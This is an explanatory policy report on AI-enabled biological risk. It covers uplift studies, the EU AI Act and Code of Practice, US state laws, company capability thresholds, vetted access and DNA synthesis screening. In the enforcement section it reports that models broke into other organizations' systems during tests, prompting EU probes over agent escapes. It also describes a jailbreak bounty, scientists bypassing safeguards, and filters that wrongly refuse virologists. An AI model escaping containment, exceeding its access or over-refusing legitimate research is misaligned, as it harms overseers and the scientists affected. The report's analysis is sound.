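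A second objection is that Hong's participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy equipment or persuade a supplier to sell them DNA. They also did each task separately, without having to use the product of one in the next, and some tasks were simpler than in real research. The share of beginners who could make a virus on their own would therefore be far lower than the study's success rate of 5 to 7 percent. Because the study had to follow safety rules and use harmless materials, nobody attempted anything as difficult as making a dangerous pathogen.

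Other features of the trial made the work harder than it would be for a determined person. Participants could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue after eight weeks. Someone with a year to spare could keep trying and might learn to use the chatbots better. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

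The third objection, that early demonstrations such as the 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no comparison group, doesn't apply to the newer studies. The debate is now about how much the measured differences matter. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter essay about the study by Zhang and colleagues, objects that 17 percent accuracy is still low competence and that nobody in the study worked in a laboratory. Both points are correct, but 17 percent is an average over very hard questions, and the same beginners outscored experts on the two tests about viruses and pathogens.

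Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom to test. There are far more beginners than experts, but beginners need much more help to become dangerous, so AI might make some trained biologists dangerous first. Trials with beginners could then keep giving reassuring results after that had happened. The METR post calls for researchers to start piloting experiments with experts now. These would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and tasks that require doing something new have no established procedure to judge them against. Testing experts on more sensitive work would also need closer oversight, since a successful experiment could itself produce dangerous knowledge.

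## What AI laws and company policies require on biological risk

AI laws address biological risk by regulating the companies that build the largest general-purpose models. Those companies have to consider whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and in the EU they also have to reduce that risk. The laws don't regulate laboratories, and a biologist who uses a chatbot to plan an experiment has no duties under them, although the developer's efforts to comply may affect which questions the chatbot will answer.

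In the United States, requirements on biological risk from AI come from a few states' laws and from AI companies' own policies. Congress has not passed a law of this kind.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm in the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's highest figure for a specialized biological model was a tenth of that, so the duties mainly concern the large models behind chatbots.

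*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the law, lists four duties for developers. They must test the model, including by trying to misuse it as an attacker would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention biology, but Recital 110 includes chemical and biological risks among those that need attention. It gives the example of AI lowering the barriers to developing or using weapons. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but create no duties of their own.

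The experts who led the work on the EU's detailed safety guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but the duties may soon apply to more. In 2025, the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and suggested raising it or basing it partly on capabilities. A capability test would make more sense for biological risk, because computing power doesn't show how much a model knows about viruses.

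### How the Code of Practice treats biological risk

That detailed guidance is a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to show the Commission that it meets them.

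Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave out biological risk, even if it considers the danger remote.

The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers accidents as well as attacks. It describes how a model could add to the danger, either by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or by significantly increasing the harm they could do. These are close to Sandbrink's two worries from 2023.

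The company first defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must use tiers for biology, but it can use different criteria for some other risks. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its existing models.

Next, the company develops scenarios in which the model contributes to harm, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate". It then compares the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and people can get around safeguards.

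The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again.

The main weakness of this process is that each company chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of an attack and no test score that would stop a release, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about equally capable models. But they must justify their choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office receives each company's unredacted safety framework, and a report on each model before it goes on sale, so its staff can see if one company is much more lenient than the others.

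Under the Code, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They should also have access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Participants in RAND's 2024 study did not have access to one.

The Code lists uplift studies as an example of a testing method but doesn't require them. It suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most tests. That is plenty of time for a set of written questions, but only half the length of the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025. A company can therefore follow the Code without finding out whether its model helps people do laboratory work.

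### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

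According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office starts by requesting information from the developer and can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets officials ask for the model's weights, its source code and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what they tested, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

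The Commission's most important power for biology could be a temporary ban. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright.

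Enforcement has since concentrated on cyberattacks. In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

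The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity, but that highly capable models might be used to develop biological weapons in the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Applying that rule strictly would discourage companies from publishing alarming test results. The Code avoids this by judging the risk that remains after safeguards.

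The AI Office may also find it hard to check what companies tell it. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Verification is especially difficult in biology, where the office would need people who understand both AI and dangerous pathogens. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

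### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the first state law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California's SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a biological weapon.

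The definition leaves out smaller attacks. The 2001 anthrax letters killed 5 people and made 17 others ill, so a similar attack planned with a chatbot would fall below the casualty threshold. The law also excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Uplift studies make a similar comparison between AI models and other sources.

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the official summary published by CalMatters, large developers must publish and follow a framework describing their approach to safety. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain catastrophic-risk assessments. All developers covered by the law must report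 critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Systemic risk, including biological attacks and accidents under the Code | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Similar to California's after amendment |
| Companies covered | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers of the most advanced models |
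| Main duty | Test models and reduce systemic risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

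New York's legislature originally defined critical harm in the RAISE Act as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns the risks of the most advanced models.

California's law makes a company's promises enforceable. If a developer commits in its safety framework to testing every model for biological risk and then skips a test, the attorney general can sue. But the state doesn't decide how much risk is too much or which safeguards a company needs, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The EU goes further by requiring companies to reduce systemic risk regardless of what they have promised.

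The penalties differ just as much. A $1 million penalty is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, and the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more.

### No federal law, and a voluntary accord

Congress had not enacted a broad AI law by 16 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, but several bills touched on biology. One would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes measures against AI's unintended use to develop biological and other weapons. Another would have the next federal biodefense assessment examine engineering biology. A third concerns preparing biological datasets for use in AI models, which could help researchers but would do little by itself to prevent misuse.

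These bills will also lapse when the current Congress ends. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by Uuk. That could help a new bill, but President Trump could still veto it.

The closest thing to a national standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that biosecurity is one of the areas the controls should cover. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but naming biosecurity makes it harder for a signatory to argue that its auditors don't need to review it.

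Anthropic had proposed a stronger framework for governments in June. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI systems that automate research and development. Developers would have to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A second part deals with preparing society for biological and cyber threats that get past these measures.

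Anthropic's proposal would put duties on AI developers, unlike the letter on DNA screening that its chief executive signed that month. The proposal would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which could suit Anthropic because it already pays for tests and safeguards. The proposal has no legal effect unless a government adopts it.

### How company thresholds work

A company with a biological risk policy defines a dangerous level of capability, tests whether each new model has reached it, and adds certain safeguards if so. The EU's Code formalized this practice, and California requires large developers to publicly describe their version of it.

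OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "High" level for biology at a model that could give someone with basic technical training enough meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline for comparison was the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a company can't overlook a large increase that came in small steps. A new model might be only slightly more helpful than last year's and still be far more helpful than anything available in 2021.

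OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI did not have definite proof that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. It released the model with stronger safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests and automatic monitoring of conversations.

Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards. Both companies acted before they had clear evidence of danger. The laboratory trial that summer did not show that they were wrong, since its results did not rule out a moderate effect.

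Anthropic now uses two levels, which appear in its September 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. It also involves different people, since someone trying to create a novel weapon would probably need to have expertise and money already.

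A test for CB-1 can therefore use beginners and well-understood tasks. Testing for CB-2 is much harder because it would be unsafe to have experts try to make a new weapon with a model's help. The company has to rely instead on harmless substitutes, written plans and specialists' opinions. Anthropic's June judgment that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 depended partly on how convincing those substitutes were.

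In May 2026 OpenAI published a new governance framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The EU's Code requires companies to assess the same four risks. This overlap suggests that European rules are influencing the policies American companies write for all their models, but the companies may also have influenced the Code, since its drafters consulted them.

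A company can usually change its policy without anyone else's permission. It might do so for a good reason, such as a better test, or because a competitor is about to release a more capable model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain major changes, so outsiders can at least see them.

### Who checks the companies' judgments

The company makes the first judgment. Its staff know the model best, but they also work for a business that loses money when a release is late. Outside testing can correct for this conflict of interest if the testers have enough time, access and freedom to publish.

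The EU's Code requires outside tests of systemic risks before release. A company can skip them if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looks for qualified testers early and can't find any. The second exception could matter in biology, because few organizations have the right specialists and secure facilities. A company that uses this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

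After release, signatories must also give independent researchers free access, usually including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days unless they have an exceptional reason, such as a finding that would make misuse easier. That exception might apply quite often to discoveries about pathogens.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for biological risk under voluntary agreements, so it can warn a company but can't stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position, with no regulation to enforce, but the leaders of the Code's safety chapter praised it for hiring top technical staff. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that both lack, but its staffing is weak.

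An ideal arrangement would combine the British institute's expertise with the AI Office's powers. For now, a government specialist in Washington or London who learns that a model is unusually helpful with pathogens may have to rely on persuasion.

Companies also invite the public to attack their safeguards. The Congressional Research Service describes an OpenAI competition with a reward of up to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past ChatGPT's biological safeguards in general, not just for one question. A successful entry shows a weakness the company can fix. If nobody succeeds, the result is less informative, because the most skilled attackers may not have entered.

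### Refusals and vetted access

The simplest safeguard is for a chatbot to refuse dangerous questions, but a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same ones. Refusals therefore mainly affect the scientists who work most closely with dangerous biological agents, including those who develop treatments.

An average error rate can hide this harm. Suppose that a filter wrongly blocks 1 in 50 questions from virologists and 1 in 5,000 from everyone else, and that virologists ask 1 in every 1,000 questions. The overall error rate would be about 1 in 4,500. That would look low to the company, even though a virologist who asked 50 questions a week would be wrongly refused about once a week.

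There is little evidence on how often this happens. The study by Zhang and colleagues provides little because its participants were beginners answering test questions, not virologists at work. The signatories of the EU's Code recognized the problem and agreed that developers should look for methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and that this takes more technical effort than blocking a whole subject.

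Vetted access is one such method, and the Code lists it as an example of a safeguard. The developer checks who a scientist is, where they work and why they need the model, then relaxes some filters for that account. This is easier to do for a chatbot than for most biological design tools, because the company already hosts the chatbot.

Credentials are an imperfect guide to intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions, though it did not claim they meant harm. These scientists might well pass a check of their qualifications. Vetting would also do little to stop someone from borrowing a colleague's approved account.

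A developer should keep monitoring approved accounts and relax only the filters that a project needs. A group that studies flu vaccines, for example, doesn't need unrestricted help with toxins. This would reduce the damage from a mistaken approval, but it takes more staff time than a single yes-or-no decision.

Vetting can also be unfair to scientists outside well-known institutions. A large university has a biosafety office that can vouch for its staff, but a small company or a laboratory in a poorer country may not. Strict checks by the AI developer leave these scientists with a worse tool, but someone could get past lenient checks by inventing a small company. DNA suppliers have the same difficulty with new customers. AI developers and DNA suppliers could save work by recognizing each other's checks, but one mistaken approval would then give someone access to both the AI tool and synthetic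 DNA.

### The limits for openly released models

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor conversations, vet users or close accounts, and other people can remove the model's refusals.

An open license doesn't exempt a developer from the EU's duties. Arab48 explains that some open models are free of certain documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. The Code also requires safeguards to suit the way a company releases its model and to withstand attempts to retrain it. A developer publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities would therefore have to show that the risk was acceptable even after someone had removed the model's refusals. The developer could try leaving pathogen data out of training, as some makers of design tools do, or keep the weights private at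 first and watch how people use the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that gets this wrong and order it to withdraw the model, but it can't recall downloaded copies. The assessment before release therefore matters more than it does for a hosted model. The Commission also has less influence over a foreign developer with little business in the EU.

Open releases also affect the rules for other companies. Under the Code, a company doesn't have to meet the security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This is sensible for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But each more capable open release exempts more models, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology.

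California's law makes an exception for public information only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't claim the exception for its chatbot's help with a weapon by showing that an open model would have given the same answer.

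## One project under each set of rules

Suppose a team wants to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It trains an AI model on the genomes of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and uses it to generate new genomes. The team then orders DNA for the best designs, builds the viruses, tests them on a common gut bacterium and publishes the model for anyone to download.

The researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute who made 16 working phages with the Evo models did much the same. There is also a medical need, since drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, according to a federal estimate cited in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*.

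The table shows how the rules apply to three teams doing this project: a US university with a federal grant, a US company with only private money, and a company in the EU. We assume that the 2026 screening policy is in full force and that none of the pending bills has passed. We also assume that the model is small, writes only DNA sequences and was not trained on data from any virus that infects humans.

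| Step | Team | Rule | Binding? | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model | University | 2026 research policy: the lead scientist must assess the project and sign a statement | As a condition of funding | The university and the funding agency |
| | Both companies | None that clearly applies | – | Nobody outside the company |
| Producing the design | University | 2026 research policy, which does not prohibit design on a computer | As a condition of funding | The university and the funding agency |
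| | Both companies | None that clearly applies | – | Nobody outside the company |
| Ordering the DNA | University | 2026 screening policy | As a condition of funding | The supplier and a verified screener, both of which NIST tests |
| | US company | Federal guidance; California's law if the supplier makes or sells DNA there | Guidance no, California's law yes | The supplier; California's attorney general can sue |
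| | EU company | The industry's protocol, if the supplier is a member | No | The supplier |
| Building and testing | University | NIH's biosafety rules and the 2026 research policy | As a condition of funding | The university's committees and the funding agency |
| | US company | General workplace-safety law | Yes | Workplace-safety inspectors |
| | EU company | EU rules on genetically modified microorganisms | Yes | A national authority |
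| Releasing the model | All three | None that clearly applies | – | Nobody outside the team |

The ban on biological weapons applies to all three teams throughout, but it does not restrict peaceful work. A team that later wants to give the virus to patients will need permission from a medicines regulator, whoever pays for the project.

### Where the three teams differ

The university's duties begin before it applies for the grant, when its lead scientist must sign the statement. But a phage that kills a gut bacterium in a dish is very unlikely to do serious harm to society, so the project should need paperwork but no independent review.

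The American company has no such paperwork, but accepting a single grant could require it. The U.S. government counts companies as research institutions under the policy, so the company would then have to check all its life-science research, including this project. A company that wants to avoid these checks has a reason to turn down a small grant.

All three teams could order from the same supplier, and their orders would probably pass because the new genomes resemble those of harmless natural phages. The three cases differ in whether anyone has tested the supplier's screening. The EU company may still benefit from American rules. A German supplier adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy organization that helped organize the June letter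 to Congress. California's law also covers DNA that a company makes in the state and ships abroad.

The two companies' legal duties differ most for laboratory work. A 2009 EU directive covers contained work with genetically modified microorganisms, including viruses. The EU company must assess the risk, choose suitable containment and notify its national authority before it first uses the premises for this work. These duties don't depend on who funds the project or whether a person or a computer designed the genome. The American company has no equivalent federal duty. It may follow NIH's biosafety rules voluntarily, and some local governments, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, require companies to follow them.

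No rule clearly applies when any of the teams releases its model, or when the companies train theirs. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover a model that writes only DNA, and this one is far too small to fall under California's law on advanced AI. This gap does little harm here because the model was trained only on phage data.

But suppose the team had added viruses that infect humans to the training data. The rows for training and release would barely change. The first serious obstacle would come when the team ordered DNA, and it would be weak if the supplier didn't screen orders. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University have this situation in mind when they argue that other developers may be less careful than the Evo team. According to Scientific American, they want new oversight, possibly from NIH and the World Health Organization. NIH could attach conditions to its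 grants, but the World Health Organization could mostly only advise.

### What each kind of rule attaches to

Pathogen rules apply to materials, places and people, such as a listed virus, the laboratory that stores it and the staff with access to it. AI rules apply to developers, usually only those whose models exceed a certain size or level of capability. Funding rules depend on who pays for the research, so two teams running identical experiments in the same city can have different duties.

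None of these rules covers the American company's project, because its virus isn't on the list of select agents, its model is too small, and it takes no federal money.

The three kinds of rule also differ in how they cover something new. The select agent program doesn't cover a new virus until officials list it. But the EU's directive covers genetically modified microorganisms in general and makes the laboratory assess each one, so it covers a new modified virus from the first day. The drawback is that the laboratory makes the first assessment of its own work.

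Because AI rules do not depend on a list of organisms, a developer that has to test for biological risk can check whether its model would help with a threat that nobody has named, provided the testers think of it. But the rules could miss a new kind of model. A small genome model would fall below the computing thresholds even if it turned out to be better at designing viruses than any large chatbot, much as a new virus falls outside a list. A threshold based on capability would solve this only if someone tested small models, which nobody is currently required to do.

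Funding rules can rely on reviewers' judgment instead of a list, as the 2026 research policy does, and the government can change the terms of its grants without waiting for Congress. But funding rules don't cover privately funded work.

### The case for the DNA order

Specialists disagree about which of these points deserves the most effort. IFP and Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder, favor the DNA order. Their views are not independent, because Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio describe the essay IFP published as their own strategy.

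The essay reports on several months of work by its writers and their research partners, who compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They concluded that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also reveals who the customer is and what they want to make, while an order for pipettes reveals very little. Only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, and about 70 percent of them are in the United States, China and the EU. The global map by Zakaria and colleagues shows more than 700 suppliers, presumably because it includes companies that sell other kinds of synthetic DNA.

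This control also has few opponents. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed the June letter alongside the heads of AI companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's statement *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). ChinaTalk suggests that the United States and China could agree on screening more easily than on limits to AI, because screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers and costs model developers little.

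IFP argues, contrary to a common objection, that screening is still useful when one supplier is careless, because a person who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden car tracker. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced the tracker, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one.

The comparison with car trackers helps less than it seems to, because DNA screening has to be far more common than the trackers were. If 2 percent of cars have a tracker, a thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64 percent chance of taking at least one that does. Someone who needs only a few orders of DNA would run a much smaller risk at the same coverage. In IFP's own model, too, screening achieves almost nothing when few suppliers do it, improves quickly once 50 to 60 percent take part, and reduces risk substantially at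 about 80 percent.

IFP knows of no case in which someone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. That is reassuring, but it also means nobody can check the model's assumptions about attackers against real cases. The 80 percent figure is best read as a reason to want high coverage, but the exact number deserves little weight.

The argument also conflicts with the American rules. IFP warns against publishing a list of suppliers that screen, because the list would show attackers which ones to avoid. But a university has to know which suppliers are certified before it can buy from them, and California requires suppliers to post a public statement. Some uncertified suppliers may screen anyway, so an attacker would still take a risk, though a smaller one than IFP assumes. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of this conflict.

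The most serious doubt is how long screening will keep working, and Sentinel Bio raises it too. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that screening only gene-length DNA was no longer enough because of new ways to assemble genomes, and that many current screening methods may need repairs because of AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own. They are optimistic about fixing these problems but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective. They are also starting a program on other physical checkpoints, including contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

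Better customer checks could make up for some of what sequence screening loses. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate as a human reviewer's and cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04. At that price a supplier could afford to check every customer, but checking someone's job and publications cannot establish what they intend to do.

### The case for controlling the model

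Supporters of binding duties for AI developers want to act before anyone has a DNA design to order. A chatbot can help someone plan or troubleshoot a failed experiment, and neither involves buying DNA. The developer may also see a whole series of questions, while the DNA supplier sees only an order. Few companies build the largest models, so a regulator could examine each one closely. The EU already requires these companies to assess and reduce biological risk, and Anthropic has proposed that other governments adopt similar duties.

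This approach works well only while developers control their models, but most of the design tools that RAND and its partner rated Red are already open source. The Transformer article *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* predicts that some developers will publish chatbots with no safeguards. According to ChinaTalk, China's AI industry relies more on open models, which are harder to govern. An American law on developers would have little effect on a model that people could download from abroad.

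DNA screening has a similar problem, since about a third of suppliers are in China. But a foreign supplier has to make and ship a physical product for each customer, and it can lose access to the American market. A published model can be copied any number of times without its developer's help.

Extending developers' duties to small biological models would close the gap in the table, but the university's phage team would then have to document and test a model that poses little danger, probably without any compliance staff. A narrower rule could apply only to models trained on especially sensitive data.

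### The case for controlling the training data

The phage project is good evidence for controls on data. The Evo developers left out viruses that infect humans, and their models still produced working phages. Scientific American reports that the models had learned from more than two million phage genomes, the data this kind of medical work needs. A control limited to the most dangerous human viruses would therefore have hardly affected this team's work. It would also still offer some protection after a developer published the model, when refusals and customer checks no longer help.

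The main objection is that further training can restore some of the missing knowledge. Inglesby and Hanke consider it an open question how easy that would be and how much ability the model would regain. The control would also hinder a vaccine team more than the phage team, because the vaccine team may need the restricted data.

### The case for preparing for any outbreak

Gigi Gronvall calls for more spending on vaccines and hospitals, partly because of a gap in screening. As 王 reports, she points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Preparedness does not require guessing which of these methods an attacker will use.

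In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues write that AI, cheaper DNA and laboratory automation are giving more people abilities that once required a state program. The more people a government has to stop, the more likely one of them will succeed. A country that can detect an outbreak early, trace its source and treat people quickly would suffer less from an attack, which might also deter attacks.

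That deterrent would work best on a government or group with a strategic goal. It would do less to discourage someone who wanted to cause fear or didn't care about the outcome, but early detection would still limit the damage.

Preparedness is also slow, and even a very good response starts after the first people have become ill. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. It expects that an attack in the near future would again bring lockdowns and a long wait for vaccines.

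The two camps overlap, and their disagreement is mostly about where to put extra money and political effort first. IFP calls vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment the long-term solution and describes screening as a way to buy time for them. The Belfer Center's report has a full chapter on prevention, covering general-purpose models, biological data, design tools and DNA screening.

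The answer may depend partly on how neglected each area is. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Ten more specialists would increase the first group by more than a fifth, but would barely improve the preparedness of a national hospital system.
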